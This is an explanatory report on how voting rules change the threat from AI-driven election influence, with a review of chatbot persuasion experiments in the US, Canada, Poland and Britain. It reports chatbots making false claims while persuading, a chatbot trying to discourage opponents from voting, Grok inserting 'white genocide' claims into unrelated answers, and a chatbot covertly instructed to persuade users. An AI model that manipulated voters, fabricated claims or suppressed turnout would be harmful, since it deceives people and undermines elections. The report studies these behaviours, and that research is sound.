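# How Electoral Systems Change the Threat from AI-Driven Political Influence

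## How voting rules decide which influence operations matter

An influence operation is an organised attempt to change how people vote, whether they vote or whether they accept the result. Its organisers often hide their role. Governments, parties and private groups ran such operations long before computers, using leaflets, rumours and friendly newspapers. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request, has made some of this work far cheaper, and almost anyone has been able to use it since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of the public worry is about deepfakes, which are audio, video or images in which AI makes a person appear to say or do something they never said or did.

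The first large test came in 2024. More than 60 nations held important votes that year, according to Calabrese and Müller's *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy around the World*, a study from the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA.

Most of what happens in a campaign doesn't change the vote count. A video that ten million people watch has no effect on the result if they all vote as they would have anyway. A false rumour about polling hours might decide a seat if it keeps six hundred people at home in a close district. Which of the two deserves more worry depends on the rules governing who has to vote, what voters write on the ballot, how officials turn ballots into winners, who may spend money and who owns the news. A threat model describes who might attack an election, what they can do, what they would have to change and what stands in their way. It has to start from those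 rules because the same attacker with the same tools would face a different task in Australia than in Texas.

### Four things to change

An operation can try to change who votes, usually through demobilisation, which means getting people who would have voted to stay at home. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year* puts last-minute attempts of this kind among the main uses of AI fakes. An operation can also try to change whom people choose, which is what most people mean by persuasion. It can leave that choice alone but interfere with how voters mark the ballot, so that the vote is invalid or goes to somebody they did not intend. Or it can wait for the count and attack the result. *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt*, from Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, monitors content meant to wear down trust in results.

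Other writers divide the subject differently. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues separate effects on citizens' ability to make informed choices, effects on the machinery of elections (including the disenfranchisement of voters) and effects on democracy's underlying principles. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, list the aims of mass persuasion as turnout, activism such as donating money, and vote choice. Marking the ballot should be a separate category because some ballots are complicated, and a voter who must number eight candidates can go wrong in many more ways than one who only has to mark a single box.

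The four targets also leave different evidence. Many countries record who voted, so researchers can sometimes check claims about turnout person by person. Officials count invalid ballots. Vote choice is secret, so researchers can only infer it from surveys, experiments and district totals. Acceptance of the result shows up in polls, court filings and protests, sometimes weeks later, and an operation against it can succeed without changing any votes.

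### How votes become winners

Under plurality rules, each voter marks one candidate and whoever has the most votes wins, even without a majority. Britain and India elect their lower houses this way, district by district. A party's national vote total matters only through the seats it produces, so shifting votes in safe districts is wasted effort for an influence operation.

A two-round election, such as the French presidential one, sends the top two candidates to a second vote if nobody wins a majority in the first. An influence operation could therefore target the gap between the finalists, or the gap between second and third place in the first round, which affects who reaches the second. The gap between second and third can be tiny when many candidates run, even if the eventual winner is well ahead.

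Instant runoff produces a majority in one round of voting. Voters number the candidates in order on a ranked ballot, which Australians call preferential voting. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes, transfer those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. The result can depend on the preference flow, which is how an eliminated candidate's votes divide among the remaining candidates. An influence operation may therefore benefit from changing voters' second choices even if their first choices don't change.

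In a party-list election, voters choose between parties in a district with several seats, and each party receives seats roughly in proportion to its votes. A single margin seldom decides the whole result. A few thousand votes move one seat, which matters a lot if one seat separates two possible coalitions and hardly at all otherwise. Many countries also give no seats to parties below a threshold, often around five per cent of the vote, which makes a party close to the threshold an obvious target for influence operations.

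Three further rules or conditions can matter in all of these cases. The first is compulsory voting, a legal duty to vote that is usually backed by a fine. To the extent that the state enforces it, anyone who wants to keep voters at home has to outweigh both the fine and the habit of voting. Compulsory voting also brings out people who follow politics very little, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them easier to influence.

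Spending rules affect reach, the share of voters who encounter a message. A spending cap limits what a party, candidate or outside group may spend on a campaign, and other rules ban certain kinds of advertising or require buyers to identify themselves. Such limits still matter when AI content is cheap because, as Simon and Altay observe, AI lowers the cost of writing a personal message for every voter but not the cost of delivering it. A cap does little to stop a foreign government that ignores it or a video that people share for free.

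Media concentration also affects how many people a story reaches. If one owner holds a large attention share, meaning a large part of the public's total news consumption, a single editorial decision can give a false story an audience that an outsider would have to buy or win one platform at a time. The owner can also limit a story's audience by not covering it.

### The arithmetic

A rough estimate of what an operation achieves needs four numbers:

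votes changed = voters × reach × effect × share of the effect that lasts until polling day

The effect of a message here is the percentage-point change in how many of the people who see it vote a certain way. Suppose everyone in an electorate of one million votes. A message reaches 10 per cent of them and moves 2 in every 100 of those it reaches, and half of that effect lasts until polling day. The result is 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.5, or 1,000 votes. Because the terms multiply, a message that is ten times as persuasive but reaches a tenth as many people produces the same number of votes.

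It is easy to forget that the effect of persuasion fades. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for a pro-immigration policy, and participants gave their views immediately afterwards and again five weeks later. The effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale, so about 57 per cent of it lasted. This gives some idea of how quickly persuasion fades, though the study measured opinions on a policy in a paid survey, and votes may well behave differently.

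Reach and effect are also usually related, though the formula treats them as independent. The people who encounter a partisan fake outside an experiment are disproportionately those who already agree with it and would vote the same way without it. Multiplying the average effect from an experiment, where researchers decide who sees what, by the raw audience size will therefore overstate the number of votes changed.

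The next factor is the margin, the gap in votes that would have to close to change who wins. Suppose candidate A leads candidate B by 1,000 votes in a two-candidate race. Each voter who switches from A to B shrinks the gap by two, because A loses a vote and B gains one, so 500 switches produce a tie and 501 make B the winner. Each A supporter who stays at home shrinks the gap by only one, so B would need 1,001 abstentions to win. In general, B wins when 2*s* + *a* is greater than *M*, where *s* is the number of switches, *a* is the number of abstentions among A's supporters, and *M* is A's original margin.

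The 1,000 votes in the invented example would therefore overturn any lead smaller than 2,000 if they were all switches from A to B, and any lead smaller than 1,000 if they were all A supporters who stayed home. Either way, they would fall far short of overturning a lead of one percentage point, which is 10,000 votes in that electorate. An experiment that finds two more people in a hundred backing B also doesn't show what those two would otherwise have done. If they had been undecided and would not have voted, each changes the margin by one vote.

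A second handicap of demobilisation is that it can keep supporters of both sides at home, and only the difference between them changes the margin. If a discouraging message stops 600 of A's supporters and 400 of B's from voting, 1,000 people abstain but A's lead shrinks by only 200. At that ratio, the attacker needs more than 5,000 abstentions to overturn a lead of 1,000. The advantage of demobilisation is that it requires a smaller change of mind, because A's supporters can stay at home without liking B.

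To affect a result, an influence operation also has to change votes in the right place. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that the AI videos around one mayoral campaign served mainly to spread among online influencers who already liked the candidate. That can bring in money and followers, but people outside the city can't vote for its mayor.

### What incident counts record

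Much of the public evidence on AI in elections consists of lists of incidents, which show that someone made something and someone else noticed it. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in one such list, the WIRED AI Elections Project, for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Of 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used AI for campaigning, 19 seemed meant to improve the material, for example by translating a speech. Four entries were financial scams that used a politician's face, and one "AI" video featured a hired actor. For each deceptive case, they estimated that a similar fake made without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

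Kapoor and Narayanan concede that 78 is a suspiciously small number for a year of elections worldwide. Either deepfakes were rare or the database misses many of them. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries. Counts from a defined body of material are more informative, and they were also low. Simon and Altay cite a study of two million WhatsApp messages in India that found AI content in fewer than two dozen of 1,858 viral messages.

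Public lists of AI fakes can give too much weight to harmful deepfakes and still miss convincing ones. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections, we're still working* explains that the AI Political Archive was created partly because public accounts focused on the most harmful deepfakes and on national politicians. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to flatter their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks. A count of deceptive fakes will miss most of that use. Convincing fakes may also go undetected. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads, but it called its estimate "almost certainly" low, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of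 U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

View counts are a somewhat better guide to an ad's effect on votes, but not as good as they look. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, reported that AI-generated ads about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, had drawn roughly 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June 2026. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so if the average viewer saw the ads seven times, they reached 200,000 people. Some of those people will have scrolled past, and the figure doesn't show how many were undecided.

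Talarico won, although Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. He might have won by more without the fakes, so his victory doesn't show that they had no effect. A more common mistake is to assume that a fake caused its target's defeat. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, a fake audio clip that implicated the pro-European candidate in electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. Whether the clip changed votes is unknown, and finding out would require a comparable group of voters who never heard it. Simon and Altay think that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian feeling probably explain both why the clip spread and why the pro-Russian candidate won.

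### Has the danger been overestimated?

Simon and Altay's essay makes the fullest case that AI misinformation is unlikely to have much effect. They argue that it has to reach people and then persuade them, and both are hard. The main limit is attention. Voters in a campaign already get more messages than they can take in, and most rely on a few familiar sources. The small group that consumes a lot of false news seeks it out, and could find plenty before AI. Better fakes don't help much either, because people judge a video largely by who shares it, and AI can't easily create a trusted source.

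Doubts about AI's power to persuade voters rely on field experiments that predate chatbots. A meta-analysis of 40 of these experiments found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. A later experiment showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each over eight months and found small effects on turnout. Tailoring messages to individuals, AI's supposed strength, has added little in tests so far. It also needs data that campaigns often lack, and delivering the messages still costs money. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than one per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers handled during the 2024 elections.

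Kapoor and Narayanan reach a similar view from the supply side: fakes were already cheap, and distribution is the hard part.

I find one step in the essay weaker than the rest, so it is worth isolating.

Simon and Altay reason that if AI had swayed voters en masse, the effect would have left traces, such as gaps between the polls and the results. That holds for mass swings but not for small ones. The invented operation above moved 1,000 voters in a million, or a tenth of a percentage point. An ordinary poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not detect that shift, even in a race close enough for the shift to decide the winner. Simon and Altay allow for this, writing that the evidence rules out strong and measurable effects but does not exclude subtler ones.

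People who see a growing danger mostly look at what has changed since. Some study persuasion. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports an experiment in the journal *Nature* in which chatbots moved people towards a candidate more effectively than video or television ads do. Others study safeguards and foreign operations. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, in which most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. He also recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. This bears directly on the point about trusted sources, because the operatives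 could use outlets that readers already trusted instead of building their own, although a published story doesn't necessarily change votes.

A third group worries less about persuasion than about people losing trust in real evidence. The law professor Nate Persily, in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), expects the main harm to come from bad actors who dismiss real recordings as fakes. Simon and Altay accept that this risk is real but know of no systematic research showing that such denials have worked widely.

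The two camps disagree about persuasion less than they seem to, because they mostly discuss different terms of the formula. The sceptics' best evidence concerns reach, while the alarming experiments measure effect among people whom researchers paid to sit through a conversation. Chen and colleagues tried to cover both. They estimated that chatbot persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for conventional campaigning, but still judged conventional methods much easier to scale because few voters will talk with a campaign's chatbot. Even a captive audience may not be persuaded. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) bases its finding on a field experiment.

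Reach is also the term most likely to have changed. Simon and Altay cited a 2025 survey in which seven per cent of people got news from generative AI. By autumn 2026, one in five American voters in a survey cited by Xinhua planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and twice as many had already received election details through an AI search summary. The survey questions differ, so the two figures don't show a trend. But when a voter asks a chatbot about a candidate, anyone who can influence the answer doesn't have to win that voter's attention first.

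Kapoor and Narayanan qualify their argument in a way that matters for electoral rules. They write that it applies best to polarised, close races in which the leading parties can reach voters about equally well, so the demand for misinformation is already met. Those conditions don't hold where one side controls most of the news or can outspend the other without limit.

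## AI persuasion experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland

The experiment in *Nature* that 404 Media reported was one of a set that provides the best measurements so far of how well a chatbot can persuade a voter who agrees to talk with it. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which chatbots argued for one of the two leading candidates in each of three elections: the 2024 American presidential election (Kamala Harris against Donald Trump), the 2025 Canadian federal election (Mark Carney against Pierre Poilievre) and the 2025 Polish presidential election (Rafał Trzaskowski against Karol Nawrocki).

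### How the experiments worked

The American experiment had 2,306 participants, recruited through Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two websites that pay people to take part in research. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Harris) to 100 (strongly for Trump), rated their chance of voting from 0 to 100, and said whom they would vote for if the election were held that day. They then picked the issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them and wrote a few sentences about it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a pro-Harris or pro-Trump chatbot, regardless of whom the person supported.

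The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. The chatbot was given the participant's answers and could search the web. Afterwards everyone answered the main questions again, and 84 per cent came back for a follow-up survey more than a month later.

It isn't entirely clear whether participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A press summary from Nature Asia (2025) says they did. But according to the article's supplement, the researchers told the Americans that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained only at the end that they had instructed it to persuade. This matters when comparing the experiments with a real campaign, where voters usually know that a canvasser is trying to persuade them.

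The Canadian experiment (1,530 people) and the Polish one (2,118) followed the same plan with some changes. Every conversation was about policy. The chatbots ran on several language models, and the researchers randomly assigned restrictions to some of them, such as a ban on using facts. Canadians don't vote directly for a prime minister, so the researchers asked them which party they would choose in their local district and printed the leader's name beside each party.

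These additions address complaints in the published *Peer Review File*. The manuscript the referees reviewed covered only American experiments, and one referee objected to this focus on one country, the narrow choice of models and the untested claims about strategy.

### Candidate preference and vote choice

The table gives the differences between people who talked with opposing chatbots. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots without a handicap.

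| | United States | Canada | Poland (first round) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference, points on the 0–100 scale | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |
| Would vote for the first candidate, percentage points | Harris 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | Carney 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | Trzaskowski 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) |
| Would vote for the second candidate, percentage points | Trump 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | Poilievre 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | Nawrocki 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) |

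The top row measures something different from the other two, although the numbers are similar. A shift of ten points on the preference scale doesn't mean that ten people in a hundred switched sides. As one referee pointed out, somebody who moves from 100 to 98 doesn't change the vote count. Vote choice is the better guide to an election, even though it is still self-reported in a survey.

Every figure in the table also compares two groups that both talked with a persuasive chatbot. Suppose 50% of people would vote for a candidate without talking to a chatbot, 55% would after a chatbot praised her, and 46% would after a chatbot praised her rival. The gap between the two chatbot groups is nine points, but a campaign that used the favourable chatbot would gain only five. None of the three election experiments included a group that had a neutral conversation or no conversation, so Lin and colleagues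 could not measure this kind of gain directly.

The nearest substitute is to compare each person's answers before and after talking to the chatbot. The pro-Harris chatbot raised the share who would vote for Harris by 2.1 points, and the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4. In Canada the gains were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. In Poland each chatbot moved candidate preference about 5.2 points in its own direction, roughly half of the 9.9-point gap. But people who answer the same question twice in a quarter of an hour may change their answer for reasons unrelated to the arguments, and there is no comparison group to show how often that happened.

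A chatbot can change the margin between two candidates by more than it changes either one's support, because it can take votes from one as well as add them to the other. Harris's lead over Trump was 5.3 points larger among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked with the pro-Trump one (the sum of differences of 3.1 and 2.2 points in the two candidates' support). The same sum for Canada is 9.1 points. If the two US chatbots were equally effective, each would have changed the lead by about 2.6 points compared with no conversation.

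In the same electorate of a million, a lead of one percentage point is 10,000 votes. To close it, an attacker would need about 380,000 completed conversations at the American rate, or about 110,000 at the Canadian rate. If half of the effect faded before polling day, those numbers would double to about 760,000 and 220,000. The American figure would then require eight-minute political conversations with about three-quarters of the electorate, and an attacker with that much reach would have little need for a chatbot.

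In Poland the effect on votes also depended on the round. Participants said how they would vote in the first round and in a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, which later took place. The gap between the two groups grew in the runoff question to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki, more than twice his first-round figure. This is probably because a voter can come to prefer Nawrocki to Trzaskowski but still vote for another candidate in the first round. Averages from the regression tables suggest that only about half of the Polish sample chose either of the two in that round.

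In one conversation printed in the supplement, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot tried to win over a voter drawn to another candidate, Braun, by asking "does he have enough support to change anything?" Lin and colleagues ran the runoff analysis after seeing the data, so its result is only suggestive. Still, it fits the expectation that the same shift in opinion will produce more votes in a system where everyone eventually has to choose between two candidates.

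### How much of the effect lasted

Lin and colleagues measured persistence by checking whether the Americans who moved most during the conversation were still furthest from their starting point a month later. By this measure, 34 per cent of the change in candidate preference remained, or 25 per cent assuming that everyone who didn't return for the follow-up had gone back to their old view. The figures for vote choice were higher, at 50 per cent for Harris and 63 per cent for Trump.

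These estimates are probably too high. They compare people who reacted differently to the chatbot, and those reactions weren't randomly assigned, so the researchers call the analysis correlational. The method can also indicate persistence where there was no persuasion. Suppose a woman's settled view is 60, but she happens to answer 55 at the start, 61 after the conversation and 60 a month later. She appears to have moved six points and kept five of them, although she never changed her mind. Adjusting for the first answer, as the researchers did, removes only part of this problem.

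Comparing the two groups directly at the follow-up avoids this problem. By then, the gap in candidate preference had shrunk to 26 per cent of its original size and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Harris's vote share was still 3.0 points higher among people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, but Trump's was no higher among those who had talked with the pro-Trump one. Some of the effect may well have lasted, but too few people took part to estimate how much.

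British researchers have firmer numbers on how long persuasion lasts, though for policies rather than candidates. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. A conversation in the spring would thus do little for a candidate in the autumn. The effect of one in the last week of a campaign would have much less time to fade, but other campaigning is also heaviest that week.

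### Turnout

Lin and colleagues measured whether people would vote at all separately from whom they would choose. In the United States, the chatbots mostly persuaded people who supported the other candidate, but they also made people who already agreed with them more likely to say they would vote. Among participants whose own side the chatbot argued for, the stated chance of voting rose by 2.6 points for Trump supporters and 2.4 points for Harris supporters.

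A chatbot that argued for the other side did not significantly lower people's likelihood of voting. The estimated changes were slightly upward, and the confidence intervals rule out an average fall of more than about three-quarters of a point. The null result is more interesting because at least some of the American chatbots did try to discourage turnout. In one printed example, a pro-Trump chatbot offered to explore "why your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". Arguing politely with committed opponents seems to be a poor way to keep them from voting. Other methods could still work, such as giving people a false polling date, which doesn't depend on persuading them to stay home.

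Half or more of the Americans had put their chance of voting at 100 before the conversation, which left no room to raise it. Most of the mobilisation came from people who began below 100, among whom the gap between the friendly and the opposing chatbot was 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. Among people who began at 100, the gap was less than one point.

Results in Canada and Poland were less consistent. In Canada, neither chatbot significantly raised the stated chance of voting among its candidate's supporters as a whole. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters were 4.4 points more likely to vote after talking to a chatbot that favored him than after talking to one that opposed him. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such gain, and the gain for Trzaskowski almost disappeared when the researchers changed the chatbot's strategy. The researchers instructed the Canadian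 and Polish chatbots not to try to influence opponents' turnout, so those experiments did not test whether chatbots can discourage people from voting.

Some subgroup results probably overstate the chatbots' effect. Among Canadians whose stated likelihood of voting began below the median, it rose by more than five points after a conversation with their own side's chatbot. But among Carney's supporters who began at 100, it fell by about one point after the same treatment, which is hard to explain as an effect of being urged to vote. Lin and colleagues attributed a similar pattern in Poland to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme the second time. This would also raise answers that started unusually low, so part of the five-point rise is probably not mobilisation.

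These results are based on people's own estimates of how likely they were to vote, which nobody checked against voting records. People overstate their intention to vote even when no chatbot has encouraged them. Voting is voluntary in all three countries, and compulsory voting would leave fewer people to mobilise.

### Why the American effects were smaller

The gap in candidate preference was more than three times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. This may be because Americans had already heard about Trump for years by 2024 and had little to learn from a few more paragraphs about him.

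The data give this idea some support. In the American experiment, a statistical model based mainly on people's first answers accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in their second answers. In Canada and Poland the figure was about 80 per cent, so views there were either less settled or less precisely measured. A fourth experiment found that Americans were also quite easy to move on a less familiar subject, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Chatbots argued for and against the measure, and among 193 participants without a strong view, support differed by 22.7 points depending on which chatbot they had talked to.

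Unlike the election experiments, that experiment had a control group, whose members had only a neutral conversation. Compared with them, strong opponents of the measure moved 14.8 points towards it and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away. A general American resistance to chatbots therefore doesn't explain the limited effect in the presidential race. But a question about drugs differs from a contest between candidates in more ways than familiarity. For example, party loyalty offers voters much less guidance on the drug question.

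Party systems may also help explain why the effects differed between countries. About nine in ten Americans in the sample named Harris or Trump, about four in five Canadians named Carney's or Poilievre's party, and about half of the Poles named one of the two eventual finalists as their first-round choice. A voter who prefers a third candidate may not feel strongly about the other two, and so may be easier to sway between them. This would help explain the large effect on runoff preferences in Poland. It explains less about Canada, where most of the sample backed the two main parties and the effect was just as large.

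Differences between the experiments could also matter. Half of the American conversations were about personal qualities, which moved people less than policy did. Counting only the policy conversations raises the American gap from 2.9 points to roughly 3.8, so the subject accounts for only a little of the difference between countries. The choice of language model seems to matter little too, since the differences between models within Canada and within Poland were not statistically clear. The experiments also differed in their samples, dates, prompts and stage of the campaign.

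Experiments in three countries cannot settle why the effects differed. Researchers assigned chatbots at random but could not assign people to countries, so a comparison of Canada with the United States reflects every difference between the two. A better test would vary voters' familiarity with the candidates within one country, for example by running the same chatbots in a presidential race and in a contest between two little-known candidates for a local office. For now, the larger effects in Canada and Poland are a reason not to treat the American numbers as a ceiling, but they are not evidence that proportional or parliamentary systems, or runoffs, make people easier to persuade.

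### Facts, personal details and accuracy

These experiments support Simon and Altay's point that tailoring messages to individuals adds little. When Lin and colleagues stopped the Polish chatbots from tailoring their arguments, the gap in candidate preference fell by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. When they stopped the chatbots from using facts and evidence, the gap fell from 9.9 points to 2.2 in Poland and from 10.0 to 4.2 in Canada. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot pushed Nawrocki's own supporters slightly towards his opponent.

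In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested the question on a much larger scale, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Personalisation added about 0.4 percentage points to the persuasive effect. Models told to provide information had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, but in the British experiments a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message.

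An attacker doesn't need a stolen voter file or the largest model to persuade voters with AI. Additional training aimed at persuasion raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big AI companies would not stop someone who runs such a model privately.

The methods that made the British chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. A plausible explanation is that persuasion rises with the number of claims, and a chatbot made to produce many claims runs short of accurate ones. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* research and the British experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

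Similarly, the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants could barely tell true claims from false ones. The proportion of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's feeling that their partner had made things up.

In the American experiment, the pro-Trump chatbots made more inaccurate statements than the pro-Harris ones. One told a participant about a mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a school voucher, and the AI model that checked the passage gave it 20 out of 100 for accuracy. The political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia, point out that this happened even though the chatbots had instructions to be truthful. A candidate could therefore gain from false claims that nobody in the campaign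 wrote or wanted.

The finding that facts persuade is less secure than it looked in 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave seven newer models the information prompt that had worked in Britain and found no overall benefit. The prompt made the Claude models and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. One reason they suggest for the conflict with the Canadian and Polish results is that a chatbot forbidden to use facts may simply become worse at conversation. It seems safest to say that a chatbot without facts persuades badly, and that prompting it to use more facts doesn't reliably help.

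### Chatbots against campaign ads and human experts

Chen, Kalla and Le mainly wanted to compare chatbots with ordinary campaign material. They recruited 19,145 people for two experiments on American policy questions. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition by 20.3 percentage points compared with an unrelated video, while a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study. The 2025 work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues had found no significant difference between chatbots and human-made messages, so newer models appear to be more persuasive.

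The comparison with advertisements favors the chatbots in one respect, because participants typically had seven exchanges with them and received more than 600 words of argument, which takes far more attention than anyone gives a 30-second advertisement. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, and asked about policies, on which people may hold looser views than they do about a president. The comparison still shows that a campaign gains more from a voter who has agreed to a conversation than from one who has watched an ad.

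Campaigns have always sent people to talk to voters, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against human persuaders in text chats about British policy. They recruited ordinary members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

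The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points, the canvassers by 5.9 and the ordinary participants by 8.2. Coaching narrowed the debaters' gap only slightly, to 4.1 points, even though they could study their old conversations and see what the AI would have written in their place.

The AI's advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. An elite debater wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words almost at once. So the advantage seems to come from volume. It may not carry over to doorstep canvassing, where nobody can speak that fast, or to arguments between friends. All the human persuaders in the experiment were strangers to the people they were persuading, but most of the conversations that matter in a campaign are probably between people who know each other.

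Outside the laboratory, the more obvious difference between chatbots and champion debaters is scale. A campaign can run a hundred thousand chats if that many voters are willing to talk, but it can't hire that many debaters. However, the effect of a covertly persuasive chatbot was far weaker in everyday use.

### From opinion to action

A referee of the *Nature* article had suggested checking whether talking with a chatbot changes what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14,779 British adults and real petitions on subjects from nuclear weapons to electoral reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they left the survey page, entered a name and email address, and submitted the form. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 12.8 percentage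 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

Across versions of the chatbot, each with its own model or strategy, effects on opinion and effects on signing were uncorrelated. The versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Because this compares versions rather than individuals, it does not show that the people who changed their minds were not the people who signed. The instruction to provide information, for example, was among the best for changing opinions and came last of eight for signing, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

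The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. Both figures are imprecise because there were so few versions. A standard approximation puts the true value for the first between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the range for the second is wider. The two effects could therefore still be related, but a ranking of chatbots by their effect on opinions, such as the one from Chen, Kalla and Le, may not hold for their effect on behaviour.

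Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it. This resembles the American election results, where chatbots persuaded opponents and mobilised supporters, and here the pattern appears in actual behaviour. Persuading opponents and mobilising sympathisers are separate tasks for an attacker, and mobilising sympathisers may be the easier one under voluntary voting.

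Signing a petition is still very different from voting. Participants could sign for free within a minute of the conversation, with the form in front of them, whereas a voter has to remember the argument days or weeks later, go to a polling place, and choose in private after hearing from everybody else. A donation experiment gives a hint of how much that delay could matter. When comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues also let people donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another pound and could no longer detect an effect from either.

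## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot

In the experiments on candidates, policies and petitions, researchers paid people to talk about politics. A company that wanted to sway an election through its own chatbot couldn't arrange that. Most people open a chatbot to do things like plan a trip or draft an email, so the company would have to wait for politics to come up, or raise the subject itself and risk annoying its customers. The second approach can go badly. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball.

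In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the political scientists Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested a subtler version. They built their own chatbot, got people used to it, and then secretly told it to try to persuade some of them.

### How the experiment worked

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled, and 3,160 stayed active enough to enter the main experiment. Half of these participants were registered Democrats, compared with 39 per cent of all registered voters in the three states. They were also more likely to have voted in 2024 (83 per cent, compared with 72 per cent of all registered voters).

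The chatbot looked and worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, image generation and a voice mode. It ran on two commercial language models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Participants who already used another chatbot could import a file describing their preferences. For four weeks, all participants did small paid tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, and their average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

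The researchers then divided participants at random into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached.
- Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view on a basic income.

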